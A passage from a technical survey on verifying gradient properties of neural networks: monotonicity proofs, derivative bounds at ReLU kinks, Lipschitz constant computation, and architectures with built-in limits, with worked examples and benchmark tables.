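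Developers usually encode a categorical feature such as education by giving each category its own input, which is 1 if the applicant belongs to it and 0 otherwise. Moving from "school certificate" to "degree" then lowers one input from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1, so neither derivative alone describes the change. The gradient condition is therefore that the derivative for "degree" minus the derivative for "school certificate" is never negative along the line between the two encodings.

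Features that developers calculate from other features need similar care. For one dataset of about half a million loans, Liu, Han and colleagues require the predicted risk of default to fall with annual income and rise with the ratio of debt to income. If income rises and this ratio stays fixed, the applicant's debt has grown too. A pay rise with unchanged debt lowers the ratio, so the two requirements together cover that case, but a requirement on income alone would not.

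### The slope at a kink

The equivalence proof can ignore kinks, but a program that calculates derivatives has to return something when an input lands on one. The usual mathematical answer is the Clarke Jacobian, a set of possible slopes. It contains the limits of the gradients at nearby differentiable points as those points approach the kink, along with all weighted averages of those limits (their convex hull). For ReLU at 0, the slope is 0 on the left and 1 on the right, so the set is the interval [0, 1]. Where the network is smooth, the set contains only the ordinary gradient.

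The network from the introductory example, y = 2h₁ − h₂ with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), has two kinks that cross at (0.25, 0.25). Four linear regions meet there, with gradients (1, 3), (2, 2), (−1, 1) and (0, 0). The Clarke Jacobian at that point is the filled parallelogram with these gradients as its corners.

If the gradient's entry for feature i contains no negative number anywhere in a box, the output never decreases in that box as xᵢ increases. *Tight Remainder-Form Decomposition Functions with Applications to Constrained Reachability* (2021) proves this for a class of functions that need not be differentiable.

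Common software returns a single number instead. According to *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (2021), PyTorch and TensorFlow both use 0 as the slope of ReLU at 0. This can produce a slope that the function doesn't have anywhere. Consider

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x),

which equals x for every x and so has slope 1. The chain rule gives the slope as ReLU′(x) + ReLU′(−x). At x = 0 the software adds 0 and 0 and returns 0, although the Clarke Jacobian contains only the number 1. If the network also subtracts x/2, its true slope is 1/2 everywhere, but the software returns −1/2 at 0, which looks like a violation of monotonicity. *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* (2024) reports a similar effect with two programs that both compute the largest of four numbers. Their difference is always zero, but PyTorch can return a non-zero derivative for it.

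Such points make up a negligible part of the input space, so a randomly chosen input is almost never one of them. Features that are usually exactly 0 are more likely to cause trouble.

A verifier avoids false proofs by calculating with the whole interval. In the example, it gets [0, 1] + [0, 1] = [0, 2], which contains the true slope. The chain rule for Clarke gradients guarantees this containment in general, and *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) calls the rule crucial for proving that such methods are sound. However, calculating with whole intervals loses precision. After subtracting 1/2, the verifier gets [−0.5, 1.5] and can't determine whether the function is monotone.

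### Bounding the slope over a region

The same calculation works for a whole set of inputs at once:

1. Bound the input of every ReLU over the set, with ordinary bound propagation.
2. Use this to bound the slope of each ReLU. The slope is 1 if the ReLU's input is positive throughout, 0 if it is negative throughout, and somewhere in [0, 1] otherwise.
3. Start with the weights of the last layer and work backwards. At each layer, multiply by the slopes of the ReLUs and then by the layer's weights, until only the network's inputs are left.

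In the small network on the unit square, both ReLUs may be active or inactive, so their slopes d₁ and d₂ each lie in [0, 1]. The last layer multiplies h₁ by 2 and h₂ by −1. Going back through the ReLUs and the first layer gives

∂y/∂x₁ = 2d₁ − d₂, which lies in [−1, 2]

∂y/∂x₂ = 2d₁ + d₂, which lies in [0, 3].

This proves that y is monotone in x₂. The bounds are inconclusive for x₁, but raising x₁ from 0.2 to 0.4 with x₂ = 0 lowers the output from −0.2 to −0.4, which violates the property.

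Adding the precondition x₁ + x₂ > 0.5 keeps the first ReLU always active, so d₁ is 1 and ∂y/∂x₁ = 2 − d₂ lies in [1, 2]. On this smaller set the network is therefore monotone in x₁ as well. The set isn't a box, but the equivalence still holds because the line segment between any two of its points stays inside it. A verifier has to use the inequality itself, because describing the precondition only by a range for each input gives the whole square again.

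Bounds like these are also useful when the specification concerns only the outputs. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) describes ReluVal, a verifier that uses a backward pass over intervals to find inputs in which the network is monotone. For such an input, the lowest and highest outputs occur at the ends of its range, so the verifier doesn't have to search in between. In the small network, the lowest value of y must occur at x₂ = 0, so the verifier only has to search over x₁. Checking for monotone inputs reduced the number of splits that ReluVal needed.

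### Tighter bounds

The backward pass loses precision when it treats the ReLUs as independent. In ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), exactly one ReLU is active at any x other than 0, but interval arithmetic also allows both or neither to be active. These errors multiply over many layers.

Part of the loss occurs when a later layer passes back a coefficient J of uncertain sign and the ReLU's slope is also uncertain. If J lies in [−1.5, 1.5] and the slope in [0, 1], their product lies in [−1.5, 1.5], and interval arithmetic keeps only this range. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, keep the link to J instead. The product always lies between min(J, 0) and max(J, 0), and they enclose it between two straight lines:

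(J − 1.5)/2 ≤ product ≤ (J + 1.5)/2.

The gap between the lines is 1.5, half the width of the interval. Shi and colleagues prove that no other pair of straight lines is tighter. They also show that RecurJac, an earlier program for bounding Jacobians, follows the same procedure but uses the plain interval in this case.

If the bounds are still too loose, branch and bound can split on an undecided ReLU, so that its slope is 0 in one branch and 1 in the other. Shi and colleagues leave out a strip around the kink, for example inputs to the ReLU between −10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁹. In principle, a narrow linear region could lie entirely inside that strip and go unchecked. A verifier can avoid this by including the kink in both branches, since only slopes in the interiors of regions matter for monotonicity.

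Liu, Han and colleagues compute the exact minimum slope of a network with one hidden layer. They give each ReLU a variable that is 1 if it is active and 0 if not, then use Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, to minimise the slope over all inputs and all consistent settings of these variables. If the minimum isn't negative, the network is monotone. With 100 neurons, this took less than four seconds on a computer with 48 cores. They consider exact solutions impractical with around 1,000 such variables, but the optimiser can stop early and return a lower bound on the slope, which proves the network monotone if the bound isn't negative.

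Even this check can reject a monotone network. When the input to a ReLU is exactly 0, the inequalities allow it to be either on or off. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x/2 equals x/2, which always increases, but at x = 0 the optimiser could turn both ReLUs off and compute a slope of −1/2. This should seldom happen, because trained networks rarely contain two ReLUs that switch at exactly the same inputs. Still, the safest evidence of a violation is a pair of inputs between which the output decreases when it should not.

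### Running the derivative program on sets

The backward pass above was written for ReLU layers. Automatic differentiation, which computes gradients during training, can also help bound the derivatives of other programs, including networks with smooth activations. It adds instructions to a program to compute the derivative alongside the value. For y = sin(x) + x, the added instruction computes cos(x) + 1.

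A verifier can run the extended program on a set of inputs instead of a single input. This method, called abstract interpretation, comes from software verification. It replaces each operation on numbers with an operation on sets whose output is guaranteed to contain every possible result. For example, if x lies in [0, 1], the derivative of sin(x) + x, which is cos(x) + 1, lies between 1.54 and 2, so the function is increasing on that range.

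Automatic differentiation can work forwards from one input or backwards from one output. The backward version suits a credit model because it computes the derivatives of a single score with respect to all features in one pass.

Derivative programs are harder to bound than the programs they come from. According to Singh and colleagues, they typically contain two to five times as many operations, and many of these multiply two uncertain quantities. For example, tanh, an S-shaped activation with values between −1 and 1, has slope 1 − t·t, where t is its value. For inputs in [−1, 1], t lies in [−0.76, 0.76]. Interval arithmetic multiplies this range by itself as if the two factors were unrelated, which gives [−0.58, 0.58] for t·t and [0.42, 1.58] for the slope. The true upper limit of the slope is 1, because a square is never negative.

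A zonotope tracks some of these relations. It represents each quantity as a constant plus multiples of shared unknowns that range from −1 to 1. With x in [0, 1], interval arithmetic gives x − x the range [−1, 1], while a zonotope gives exactly 0. Laurel, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A General Construction for Abstract Interpretation*, found that zonotopes bounded a network's first derivatives up to 4.76 times as precisely as intervals did, and its second derivatives up to 6.98 times as precisely.

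Every nonlinear operation still adds a new unknown and with it some error. Laurel, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Synthesizing Precise Static Analyzers for Automatic Differentiation*, reduce the number of such steps with a tool called Pasado. It handles the whole chain-rule expression a′(x)·v at once, where a′ is the slope of the activation and v is the derivative arriving from the neighbouring layer. As Singh and colleagues describe it, Pasado

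- evaluates the expression on a grid of points,
- fits a plane to these values by linear regression,
- computes the largest distance D between the plane and the expression, and
- moves the plane up and down by D to get an upper and a lower bound.

The regression affects only how tight the bounds are. Soundness depends on D, which must be the largest distance over the entire range, not just the grid. For a fixed x, the expression is linear in v, so the largest distance occurs at the lowest or highest value of v. That leaves two one-variable problems, which Pasado solves with a method guaranteed to find every candidate point.

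These versions require smooth functions. For programs with kinks, *A Dual Number Abstraction for Static Analysis of Clarke Jacobians* (Laurel, Yang and colleagues, 2022) computes intervals that contain the Clarke Jacobian.

### The Adult income network

In a case study, Singh and colleagues apply Pasado to a network trained on the Adult Census income data. The network has two hidden layers of 10 tanh neurons each, one output and 87 inputs, 81 of which encode categories such as occupation. The study concerns five numerical features: age, years of education, capital gains, capital losses and weekly working hours.

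For each of 100 people from the test set, the analysis lets all five features vary at once by up to ε and holds everything else fixed. The developers had rescaled the features to a standard deviation of 1. Singh and colleagues translate ε = 0.4 into the original units for one such set:

| Feature | Range at ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|
| Age | 33.2 to 44.1 |
| Years of education | 9.05 to 11.1 |
| Capital gains | −1,900 to 4,060 |
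| Capital losses | −73.7 to 249 |
| Hours per week | 35.5 to 45.4 |

As in the fairness queries, the precondition includes impossible people, here ones with negative capital gains or losses.

With 100 people and five features, there are 500 derivatives to bound at each ε. A case counts as proved if the bounds exclude 0. Singh and colleagues compared three analyses:

| Analysis | Average runtime | Cases proved as ε grows |
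|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.079 seconds | Falls sharply from ε = 0.05 |
| Zonotopes | 12 seconds | Close to Pasado up to 0.2, then nearly none by 0.6 |
| Pasado | 39 seconds | Stays high between 0.2 and 0.6, then falls |

Beyond 0.6, all three fail on most features. Pasado clearly proves the most, but 39 seconds is a long time for a network with 20 hidden neurons. The verifiers in the annual competition handle output properties of networks with millions of weights.

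The count also includes cases in which the score strictly falls, so a network that lowered its prediction for every additional year of education would do as well on this measure as one that raised it. For some features, there may be no monotonicity to prove. Income tends to rise with age and then drop around retirement, so an accurate network should not be monotone in age across that range. The study compares the analyses with one another and doesn't establish whether the network satisfies a rule that a bank would want.

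In 2022, Shi and colleagues studied the same five features with a different network and precondition. For each of the first 100 people in the test set, they varied one feature at a time, but over its entire range in the dataset. The table gives the share of people for whom each method proved that the output for "high income" increases.

| Feature | Shi and colleagues | RecurJac |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 40% | 32% |
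| Years of education | 58% | 55% |
| Capital gains | 5% | 0% |
| Capital losses | 7% | 4% |
| Hours per week | 98% | 95% |

Neither method proved a decrease for anyone. Shi and colleagues conclude from the low figures that the network learned little monotonicity in capital gains and losses. That may be so, but neither method is complete, so a case can be true even if both fail to prove it. Capital gains in this dataset run from $0 to $99,999, or about 13 standard deviations. This range is much wider than in the later study, and wide ranges make the bounds loose. Searching the unproved cases for pairs of inputs where the output decreases would show how many are real violations.

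### Networks that are monotone by construction

A developer can choose a design that can't violate the rule instead of checking a finished network. The oldest method, from 1993, allows only non-negative weights on every path from the monotone features to the output. Because ReLU never decreases as its input grows, raising one of these features can't lower the output.

Requiring nonnegative weights rules out too many functions when the network uses ReLU. Such a network is always convex, so its slope can never decrease as the input grows. But a sensible credit score often rises more slowly at higher incomes, since an extra $10,000 matters much more to someone who earns $20,000 than to someone who earns $500,000. The network cannot represent even the simple function min(x, 1), which rises to 1 and then stays flat.

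*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) summarises Runje and Shankaranarayana's 2023 remedy. The developer marks each input as increasing, decreasing or unconstrained, and the first layer constrains the signs of its weights to match. Later layers use only non-negative weights but combine them with special activation functions, such as the mirror image of ReLU, −ReLU(−z), whose slope shrinks as z grows. With this function, the network can represent min(x, 1) as 1 − ReLU(1 − x). These networks can approximate any continuous monotone function.

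Another design takes maxima and minima of increasing linear functions. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) proposes a version in which each branch computes the largest of several linear functions with non-negative weights and passes it through a small monotone network. The output is the smallest of the branches' results. Each operation preserves order, so the whole network does too. The paper proves that this design can approximate every monotone function it needs to. The theorem guarantees that good weights exist, but training may not find them. Liu, Han and colleagues write that an older min-max design with the same theoretical guarantee works poorly in practice.

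### Training until the proof succeeds

Liu, Han and colleagues prefer to train an ordinary network and repeat the training until it passes their exact check. At each training step they compute the slopes at 1,024 random inputs and penalize any negative slopes. If the finished network fails the check, they multiply the penalty's weight by ten and train again. The exact check would need too many variables for deeper networks, so they split these into blocks of two layers and require each block to be monotone. This is sufficient but stricter than necessary, because a network can be monotone even if some of its blocks are not.

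The resulting networks use the extra freedom. One of them had 100,000 paths from monotone features to the output, and the product of the weights was negative on 42,972 of them. The small network has a similar path from x₁ through h₂, whose weights have a product of −1. When x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, the path through h₁ contributes 2 and outweighs it.

The table compares this method with designs that are monotone by construction. The lattice network interpolates between lookup-table entries that must increase, and XGBoost builds a model from many decision trees. The last column gives the error in predicting the number of comments on a blog post, so lower is better.

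| Method | Reoffending (COMPAS) | Loan default | Chest disease | Blog comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained until certified | 68.8% | 65.2% | 66.3% | 0.158 |
| Non-negative weights | 67.3% | 65.1% | 64.7% | 0.168 |
| Min-max network | 67.8% | 64.9% | 64.3% | 0.163 |
| Deep lattice network | 67.9% | 65.1% | 65.4% | 0.161 |
| XGBoost, monotone | 68.5% | 63.7% | 64.4% | 0.176 |

The certified networks come first on every task, but mostly by small margins. On loans they beat plain non-negative weights by a tenth of a percentage point, so the restriction to convex functions hardly mattered there. The chest disease model combines patient data with X-ray images, and the certified networks' advantage on this task depends on retraining the part of the network that processes the images, which only the certified method could do. Without that retraining, its accuracy was 62.3%, lower than any competitor's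 in the table.

All the methods in the table enforce monotonicity, so the figures don't show how accurate an unconstrained network would be. Liu, Han and colleagues compared constrained and unconstrained networks on a different task, telling pairs of handwritten digits apart, with constraints between two internal neurons and the output. The two kinds of network were almost equally accurate. In general, the effect on accuracy should depend on whether the rule is true of the data. A correct rule can even improve accuracy, since it stops the network from fitting noise, but a network whose predicted income must never decrease with age can't learn that incomes fall after retirement.

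*vPALs* (He, Yeung and colleagues, 2024) uses the comparison form in a training loop. Its networks predict how slowly programs respond on a shared computer cluster, from measurements such as the share of time that tasks spend waiting for a processor or a disk. If every measurement in one input is at least as high as in another, the predicted delay must be at least as high too. When the verifier finds a pair of inputs that breaks this rule, the loop adds the pair to the training data and retrains the network, until the verifier proves the rule or the loop reaches its limit. We can't tell from a violating pair which of the two predictions is wrong, only that they are in the wrong order.

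The rule comes from how engineers expect a computer to behave under load, and the data support it unevenly. Delay correlated strongly with the measurements in two of the five programs tested, moderately in one, and weakly in two database programs, MySQL and Redis. A weak correlation doesn't refute the rule, because other conditions may have changed at the same time. But for MySQL and Redis, a proof of monotonicity mainly confirms that the network matches the engineers' expectation, and the measurements give little reason to think that the network predicts delay better as a result.

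## Lipschitz limits: constraints on the size of the gradient

A credit score can rise with income everywhere and still differ greatly between two nearly identical applicants, because a rule about the sign of the slope does not limit its steepness. A bank might therefore also require that an extra $1,000 of income never change the score by more than 0.1. This requirement limits the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in output to change in input over a region.

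### Change per unit of input

Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, define the constant for a network f, a region X and a choice of norms for the inputs and outputs:

L = the supremum of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ over all x ≠ x′ in X.

The constant is local if X is a small ball around one input and global if X is the whole input space. Its value also depends on the choice of norms. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest absolute change in any coordinate, the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates.

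The specification "the output changes by at most L per unit of input" is a comparison between two runs:

for all x and x′ in X: ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x′‖.

If X is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, the same requirement is also a gradient property:

‖J(x)‖ ≤ L for every x in X at which the Jacobian J(x) exists.

The norm of J is the largest value of ‖Jv‖ over all steps v of length 1. For a network with one output, if the length of a step is measured in the ℓ∞ norm, the norm of J is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, because every input coordinate can change by 1 at once. If it is measured in the ℓ2 norm, the norm of J is the gradient's Euclidean length.

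For a ReLU network, the proof follows the one for monotonicity. On each stretch of the line from x to x′, the output changes by at most the largest Jacobian norm times the length of the stretch, so the total change is at most that norm times the distance from x to x′. No smaller limit would hold, because a short step inside the region with the largest Jacobian norm, in the direction that attains this norm, changes the output by exactly the norm times the length of the step.

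Jordan and Dimakis state the equality for any open set, but the set must also be convex. As with monotonicity, the gradients inside X don't limit how much the function can change across a gap in X. Their experiments use balls and cubes, which are convex, so this doesn't affect the results.

A single limit L also treats one unit of every input the same. If a lending model takes income in dollars and age in years, L allows the score to change as much for one extra dollar as for one extra year. To avoid this, the developer has to rescale the inputs first or set a separate limit for each derivative.

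### From a score margin to a safe radius

A Lipschitz limit can prove local robustness. Suppose a classifier gives an input x the label c, and the score for c exceeds the score for label j by m. If the margin function g = f_c − f_j has constant L, then for any disturbance Δ

g(x + Δ) ≥ m − L·‖Δ‖,

which is positive as long as ‖Δ‖ < m/L. Label j therefore can't overtake c within that radius. With several rival labels, the smallest of these radii counts. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2018), in *RecurJac*, add that if L is valid only within a distance R of x, the guarantee also ends at R. They get a larger radius by using a separate constant L(t) for each smaller ball of radius t. The margin then falls by at most the integral of L(t) from 0 to R, which is never more than L(R)·R.

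A network can be robust even if its Lipschitz constant is large. For example, the margin g(x) = 1 + 100·ReLU(x) never falls below 1, so the label never changes. But its Lipschitz constant is 100, so dividing the margin by the constant guarantees a radius of only 0.01 at x = 0. The guarantee is this small because the constant doesn't distinguish increases in the margin from decreases, and this margin never decreases as x grows.

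A small Lipschitz constant doesn't guarantee robustness either. As with the confidence threshold for credit models, a developer can meet the limit by scaling down all the scores, which changes no decision. A limit on L is therefore informative for a classifier only together with its margins.

### Three values for one small network

The network from the introduction computes y = 2h₁ − h₂, with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Its four linear regions have the gradients (1, 3), (2, 2), (−1, 1) and (0, 0). When the ℓ∞ norm measures input changes, the Lipschitz constant is the largest sum of the absolute values of a gradient's entries. These sums are 4, 4, 2 and 0, so the true constant is 4.

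The oldest method multiplies the Lipschitz constants of the layers. The product is a valid upper bound because the constant of a composition is at most the product of the constants of its parts. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove this rule in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. In our example, if both inputs move by at most 1, the sums in the first layer move by at most 2. The ReLUs don't enlarge this change, and the last layer multiplies it by at most 2 + 1 = 3, so the bound is 6. This bound is too high because h₁ can rise by 2 only if x₁ and x₂ rise together, and then h₂ stays the same.

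The interval bounds from the backward pass put ∂y/∂x₁ in [−1, 2] and ∂y/∂x₂ in [0, 3], so |∂y/∂x₁| + |∂y/∂x₂| is at most 2 + 3 = 5. The derivatives can't reach 2 and 3 together, because ∂y/∂x₁ = 2 only when h₂ is inactive and ∂y/∂x₂ = 3 only when h₂ is active.

If y is a classifier's margin, these values determine how much robustness each method can prove at (1, 1), where y = 3.

| Method | Constant | Proved radius at (1, 1) |
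|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 6 | 0.5 |
| Interval bounds on the gradient | 5 | 0.6 |
| Exact | 4 | 0.75 |

The margin does reach 0 at (0.25, 0.25), at a distance of 0.75, so the last radius can't be improved.

The ranking of the methods depends on the norm. In ℓ2, the layer constants are √2 and √5, and their product, √10, is exactly the length of the gradient (1, 3). Multiplying an ℓ2 bound by the square root of the number of inputs gives an ℓ∞ bound. Here that bound is 4.47, which is tighter than the interval bound, but for an image of 784 pixels the factor is 28.

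The bound also depends on the Lipschitz constants of the activation functions. Luo and colleagues found that earlier papers used 1 for the sigmoid, when the correct value is 1/4. Using 1 still gives a sound bound, but in a network with ten sigmoid layers it makes the product of the constants about a million times too high.

### Why sampled gradients prove nothing about a region

A developer can easily compute the gradient at many test inputs and take the largest norm. One gradient above the limit refutes the specification, but no number of small gradients proves it. Consider

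f(x) = 1000·(ReLU(x − a) − 2·ReLU(x − a − w) + ReLU(x − a − 2w)), with w = 0.000001.

The slope is 0 everywhere except on an interval of width 0.000002, where it is 1,000 and then −1,000. A sample of 100,000 random points between 0 and 1 misses that interval entirely about 82% of the time.

A Lipschitz constant makes samples of the output more useful because it limits how much the output can change between them. Doing the same for gradients requires a limit on how fast the gradient changes. A ReLU network has no such limit, since its gradient can jump at every kink.

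Jordan and Dimakis measured the error in estimates of the Lipschitz constant on small networks whose exact constants they had computed. Random sampling gave values 42% too low on networks that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, and 33% too low on synthetic data. CLEVER, which extrapolates from samples using extreme value statistics, was 37% too low on the first task and 28% too high on the second, so its estimates are not reliable as upper or lower bounds.

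### How hard the exact value is

Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the global ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is NP-hard. Such problems are hard even for networks with one hidden layer. Zhang and colleagues cite a proof that finding the largest ℓ1 norm of the gradient of such a network is equivalent to Max-Cut, the problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups with as many connections as possible between the groups.

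Jordan and Dimakis showed that approximation is also hard. If the exponential time hypothesis is true, meaning that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in less than exponential time, then no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate of the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant within a factor of d^(1−c), for any fixed c > 0, where d is the size of the network's description. This factor grows almost in proportion to d. The result is for the worst case, and a fast method can still do well on a particular network.

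### The methods of 2018 to 2022

RecurJac, from 2018, computes a lower and an upper bound for every entry of the Jacobian. When the derivative passed back to a ReLU has a known sign, the worst slope for that ReLU is also known, so RecurJac can fix the slope and merge the weights on either side of it. This leaves a similar problem for a network with fewer layers, and it repeats the step. Where the sign is uncertain, it uses intervals.

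Zhang and colleagues tested networks of up to ten layers, the largest with hidden layers of 128 to 2,048 neurons. They report that RecurJac gave Lipschitz constants up to 100 times smaller than those from Fast-Lip, an earlier layer-by-layer method. Computing one constant for the largest network took 10.5 seconds on a single processor core. The proved radii were still modest. For a three-layer digit classifier trained to resist changes of 0.3 per pixel, they used RecurJac to prove an average radius of 0.116 against the second most likely label.

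In 2020, Jordan and Dimakis published LipMIP, the first exact method for computing the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ Lipschitz constants. Like the exact monotonicity check in the previous section, LipMIP is a mixed-integer program with a 0-or-1 variable for each ReLU, but it covers several hidden layers and maximises the norm of the gradient. They also prove that the chain rule avoids the false slopes described in that section if the kinks cross like lines in general position, and that this holds for almost every choice of weights.

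The exact values allowed the error of other methods to be measured. The digit networks have three hidden layers of 20 neurons each, and those for synthetic data have hidden layers of 20, 30 and 20 neurons.

| Method | Digits, ball of radius 0.1 | Synthetic data, whole unit cube |
|---|---|---|
| LipMIP | exact, 69 seconds | exact, 39 seconds |
| LipMIP without whole-number constraints | 39% too high | 362% too high |
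| Fast-Lip | 63% too high | 388% too high |
| LipSDP | 114% too high | 39% too high |
| Product of layer norms | 213% too high | 997% too high |

Methods that use local information do best on the small ball, where many ReLUs never switch. On the whole cube, this advantage mostly disappears and LipSDP gives much tighter bounds.

LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, bounds the ℓ2 constant by semidefinite programming. It compares two inputs. If the value going into a ReLU changes by Δv and the value coming out by Δh, then Δh lies between 0 and Δv, so

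Δh·(Δv − Δh) ≥ 0.

The program looks for the smallest L, together with a weight λᵢ ≥ 0 for each ReLU, such that

L²·‖Δx‖² − ‖Δy‖² ≥ Σ λᵢ·Δhᵢ·(Δvᵢ − Δhᵢ)

for all values of Δx and the Δhᵢ. The right-hand side is never negative for a real pair of inputs, so the output changes by at most L times the change in the input. Both sides are quadratic, and the condition amounts to requiring that a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Solvers handle such conditions well for small matrices, but this matrix has a row for every input and every ReLU.

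The original paper also allowed weights that couple different neurons, and other researchers found counterexamples to that version. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) avoids the problem by using one weight per neuron, as in the formula above.

Shi and colleagues, whose bounds on derivatives appeared in the previous section, made the computation practical for larger networks in 2022. They treat the backward pass and the norm as extra layers of the network and apply linear bound propagation to the whole. In the small example, write g₁ and g₂ for the two derivatives and d₁ and d₂ for the slopes of the ReLUs, each between 0 and 1. Since g₁ lies in [−1, 2], |g₁| is at most (g₁ + 4)/3, and since g₂ is never negative, |g₂| = g₂. With g₁ = 2d₁ − d₂ and g₂ = 2d₁ + d₂,

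|g₁| + |g₂| ≤ (8d₁ + 2d₂ + 4)/3 ≤ 14/3,

or about 4.67, compared with 5 from intervals. Splitting on the second ReLU, so that d₂ is 0 in one branch and 1 in the other, gives the exact value of 4.

The table shows Shi and colleagues' ℓ∞ results. The first row is for one synthetic input, and the others are averages over 100 test images. For the last two rows, they had to reimplement RecurJac's method in their own program because the original couldn't handle networks of that size.

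| Network | Product of layer norms | RecurJac | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers, width 32 (exact value 12.13) | 24.31 | 12.38 | 12.28 |
| Digits, four layers | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,459 |
| CIFAR-10, six layers | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.05 million |
| TinyImageNet, six layers | 87 million | 714,000 | 25,100 |

Computing the bounds for the last two networks took 30 and 137 seconds per image. LipMIP did not find an exact value within 1,000 seconds when the width of the small network doubled to 64. Stopping LipMIP early still gives a valid upper bound, but that bound may be too loose to be useful. On a three-layer digit network, its bound after two minutes was 14,219, more than four times the product of the layer norms.

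Even the best bounds on the image networks are too high to prove much. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a constant of 25,100 allows a score to change by up to 98 when every value moves by one step of 1/255. The exact constants are unknown, so we can't tell how much of the bounds' size comes from the networks and how much from the method.

### Semidefinite bounds since 2023

More recent work has made semidefinite bounds local and faster to compute. *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (Ebihara, Dai and colleagues, 2023) uses more of the known properties of ReLUs and adds a test that can confirm a bound is exact. Its semidefinite programs are intractable for networks with hundreds of ReLUs, so the method first constructs a smaller network that behaves identically near the chosen input.

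*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) breaks LipSDP's large matrix condition into a chain of small ones, one per layer, so computation time grows linearly with depth. It also narrows the range of each neuron's slope. For example, if a ReLU stays active throughout the ball of inputs being considered, its slope is exactly 1 rather than anywhere between 0 and 1. As the ball shrinks, the Lipschitz bound approaches the norm of the Jacobian at the ball's centre.

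The largest tests used networks with 70 layers or 120 neurons per layer, with a one-hour time limit. At these sizes, LipSDP could finish in time only by splitting the network into blocks of ten layers and multiplying the results, which ignores the links between blocks. On smaller networks, the most accurate version of the new method gave bounds about as tight as those from the full LipSDP. But the scaling tests used randomly generated networks with five inputs and two outputs, whereas an image classifier has thousands of inputs.

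### Networks with a built-in limit

A developer can also choose an architecture whose Lipschitz constant can't exceed 1, however it is trained. A network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so it is enough for every layer to have an ℓ2 constant of at most 1. ReLU meets this condition, and so does a weight matrix W if WᵀW is the identity matrix, because multiplying by W then preserves the distance between any two inputs.

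Training would normally destroy this property at the first update. One solution, which Luo and colleagues describe, is the Cayley transform. The developer trains an unrestricted matrix B with Bᵀ = −B and uses

W = (I + B/2)(I − B/2)⁻¹

as the layer's weights, which always preserves distances. In two dimensions, B contains one free number b, and W is a rotation whose angle depends on b. The transform can't produce every such matrix, however. It leaves out those that exactly reverse some direction, such as a mirror reflection. Another method, Björck orthogonalisation, starts from any suitable W and repeatedly corrects it. It reaches the property only in the limit, so after finitely many steps a sound certificate has to allow for the remaining error.

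Other common components need changes too. Many deep networks add a layer's input to its output, and the constant of a sum can be as large as the sum of the constants. If each layer has a constant of 1, fifty such blocks could have a constant of 2⁵⁰. Averaging the input and output instead keeps the constant at 1. Batch normalisation subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, so it can enlarge differences when that deviation is small. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) replaces it with a layer that only subtracts the mean.

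If a network has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the difference between two of its scores changes by at most √2 times the size of the disturbance. The label therefore can't change within a radius of m/√2, where m is the gap between the two highest scores. Computing this radius takes only one run of the network, even for a new image.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and whose proved radius is at least the chosen radius. The table gives figures that *LipNeXt* (2026) reports for earlier designs at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255. In a CIFAR image, which has 3,072 values, this radius covers changing every value by 1/255.

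| Dataset | Network | Weights | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | SLL | 236 million | 73.3% | 47.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | SLL | 236 million | 47.8% | 22.2% |
| TinyImageNet | LiResNet | 83 million | 40.9% | 8.9% |
| TinyImageNet | BRONet | 75 million | 41.2% | 12.1% |

*LipNeXt* extends the approach to networks with a billion weights and reports better results on nearly every measure. The exception is AOL's 49.0%, which *LipNeXt* attributes to overfitting on a small dataset.

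More training images, including artificial ones, raise certified accuracy. Images from a generative model add up to eight percentage points, according to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of this work. On CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set adds about five points. The review describes this approach as useful but unlikely to scale indefinitely. The best CIFAR-10 network without certificates was trained on 300 million generated images and resists known attacks on 74% of test images. A stronger attack could lower that figure, whereas certified accuracy is a lower limit for every attack within the radius.

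Building the limit into a network reduces its accuracy. The CIFAR-10 networks in the table are more than 20 percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones. Ordinary training measures are not a reliable substitute for a built-in limit. In one of Jordan and Dimakis's experiments, a network trained with a penalty on large weights had a higher exact Lipschitz constant than one trained without it, while training on attacked inputs lowered the constant most.

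If the bank wants a small credit model to have a limited slope, it can compute a bound after training and keep the model's accuracy. If the requirement is only local robustness around particular images, a verifier that bounds the score margin directly usually works better, because it doesn't count steepness that leads away from the decision boundary. For a large image classifier, the bounds available after training are far too loose to give a useful limit over the whole input space, so the developer has to build the limit into the network and accept the loss of accuracy.

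## Controllers and physics models: gradients inside stability, barrier and residual conditions

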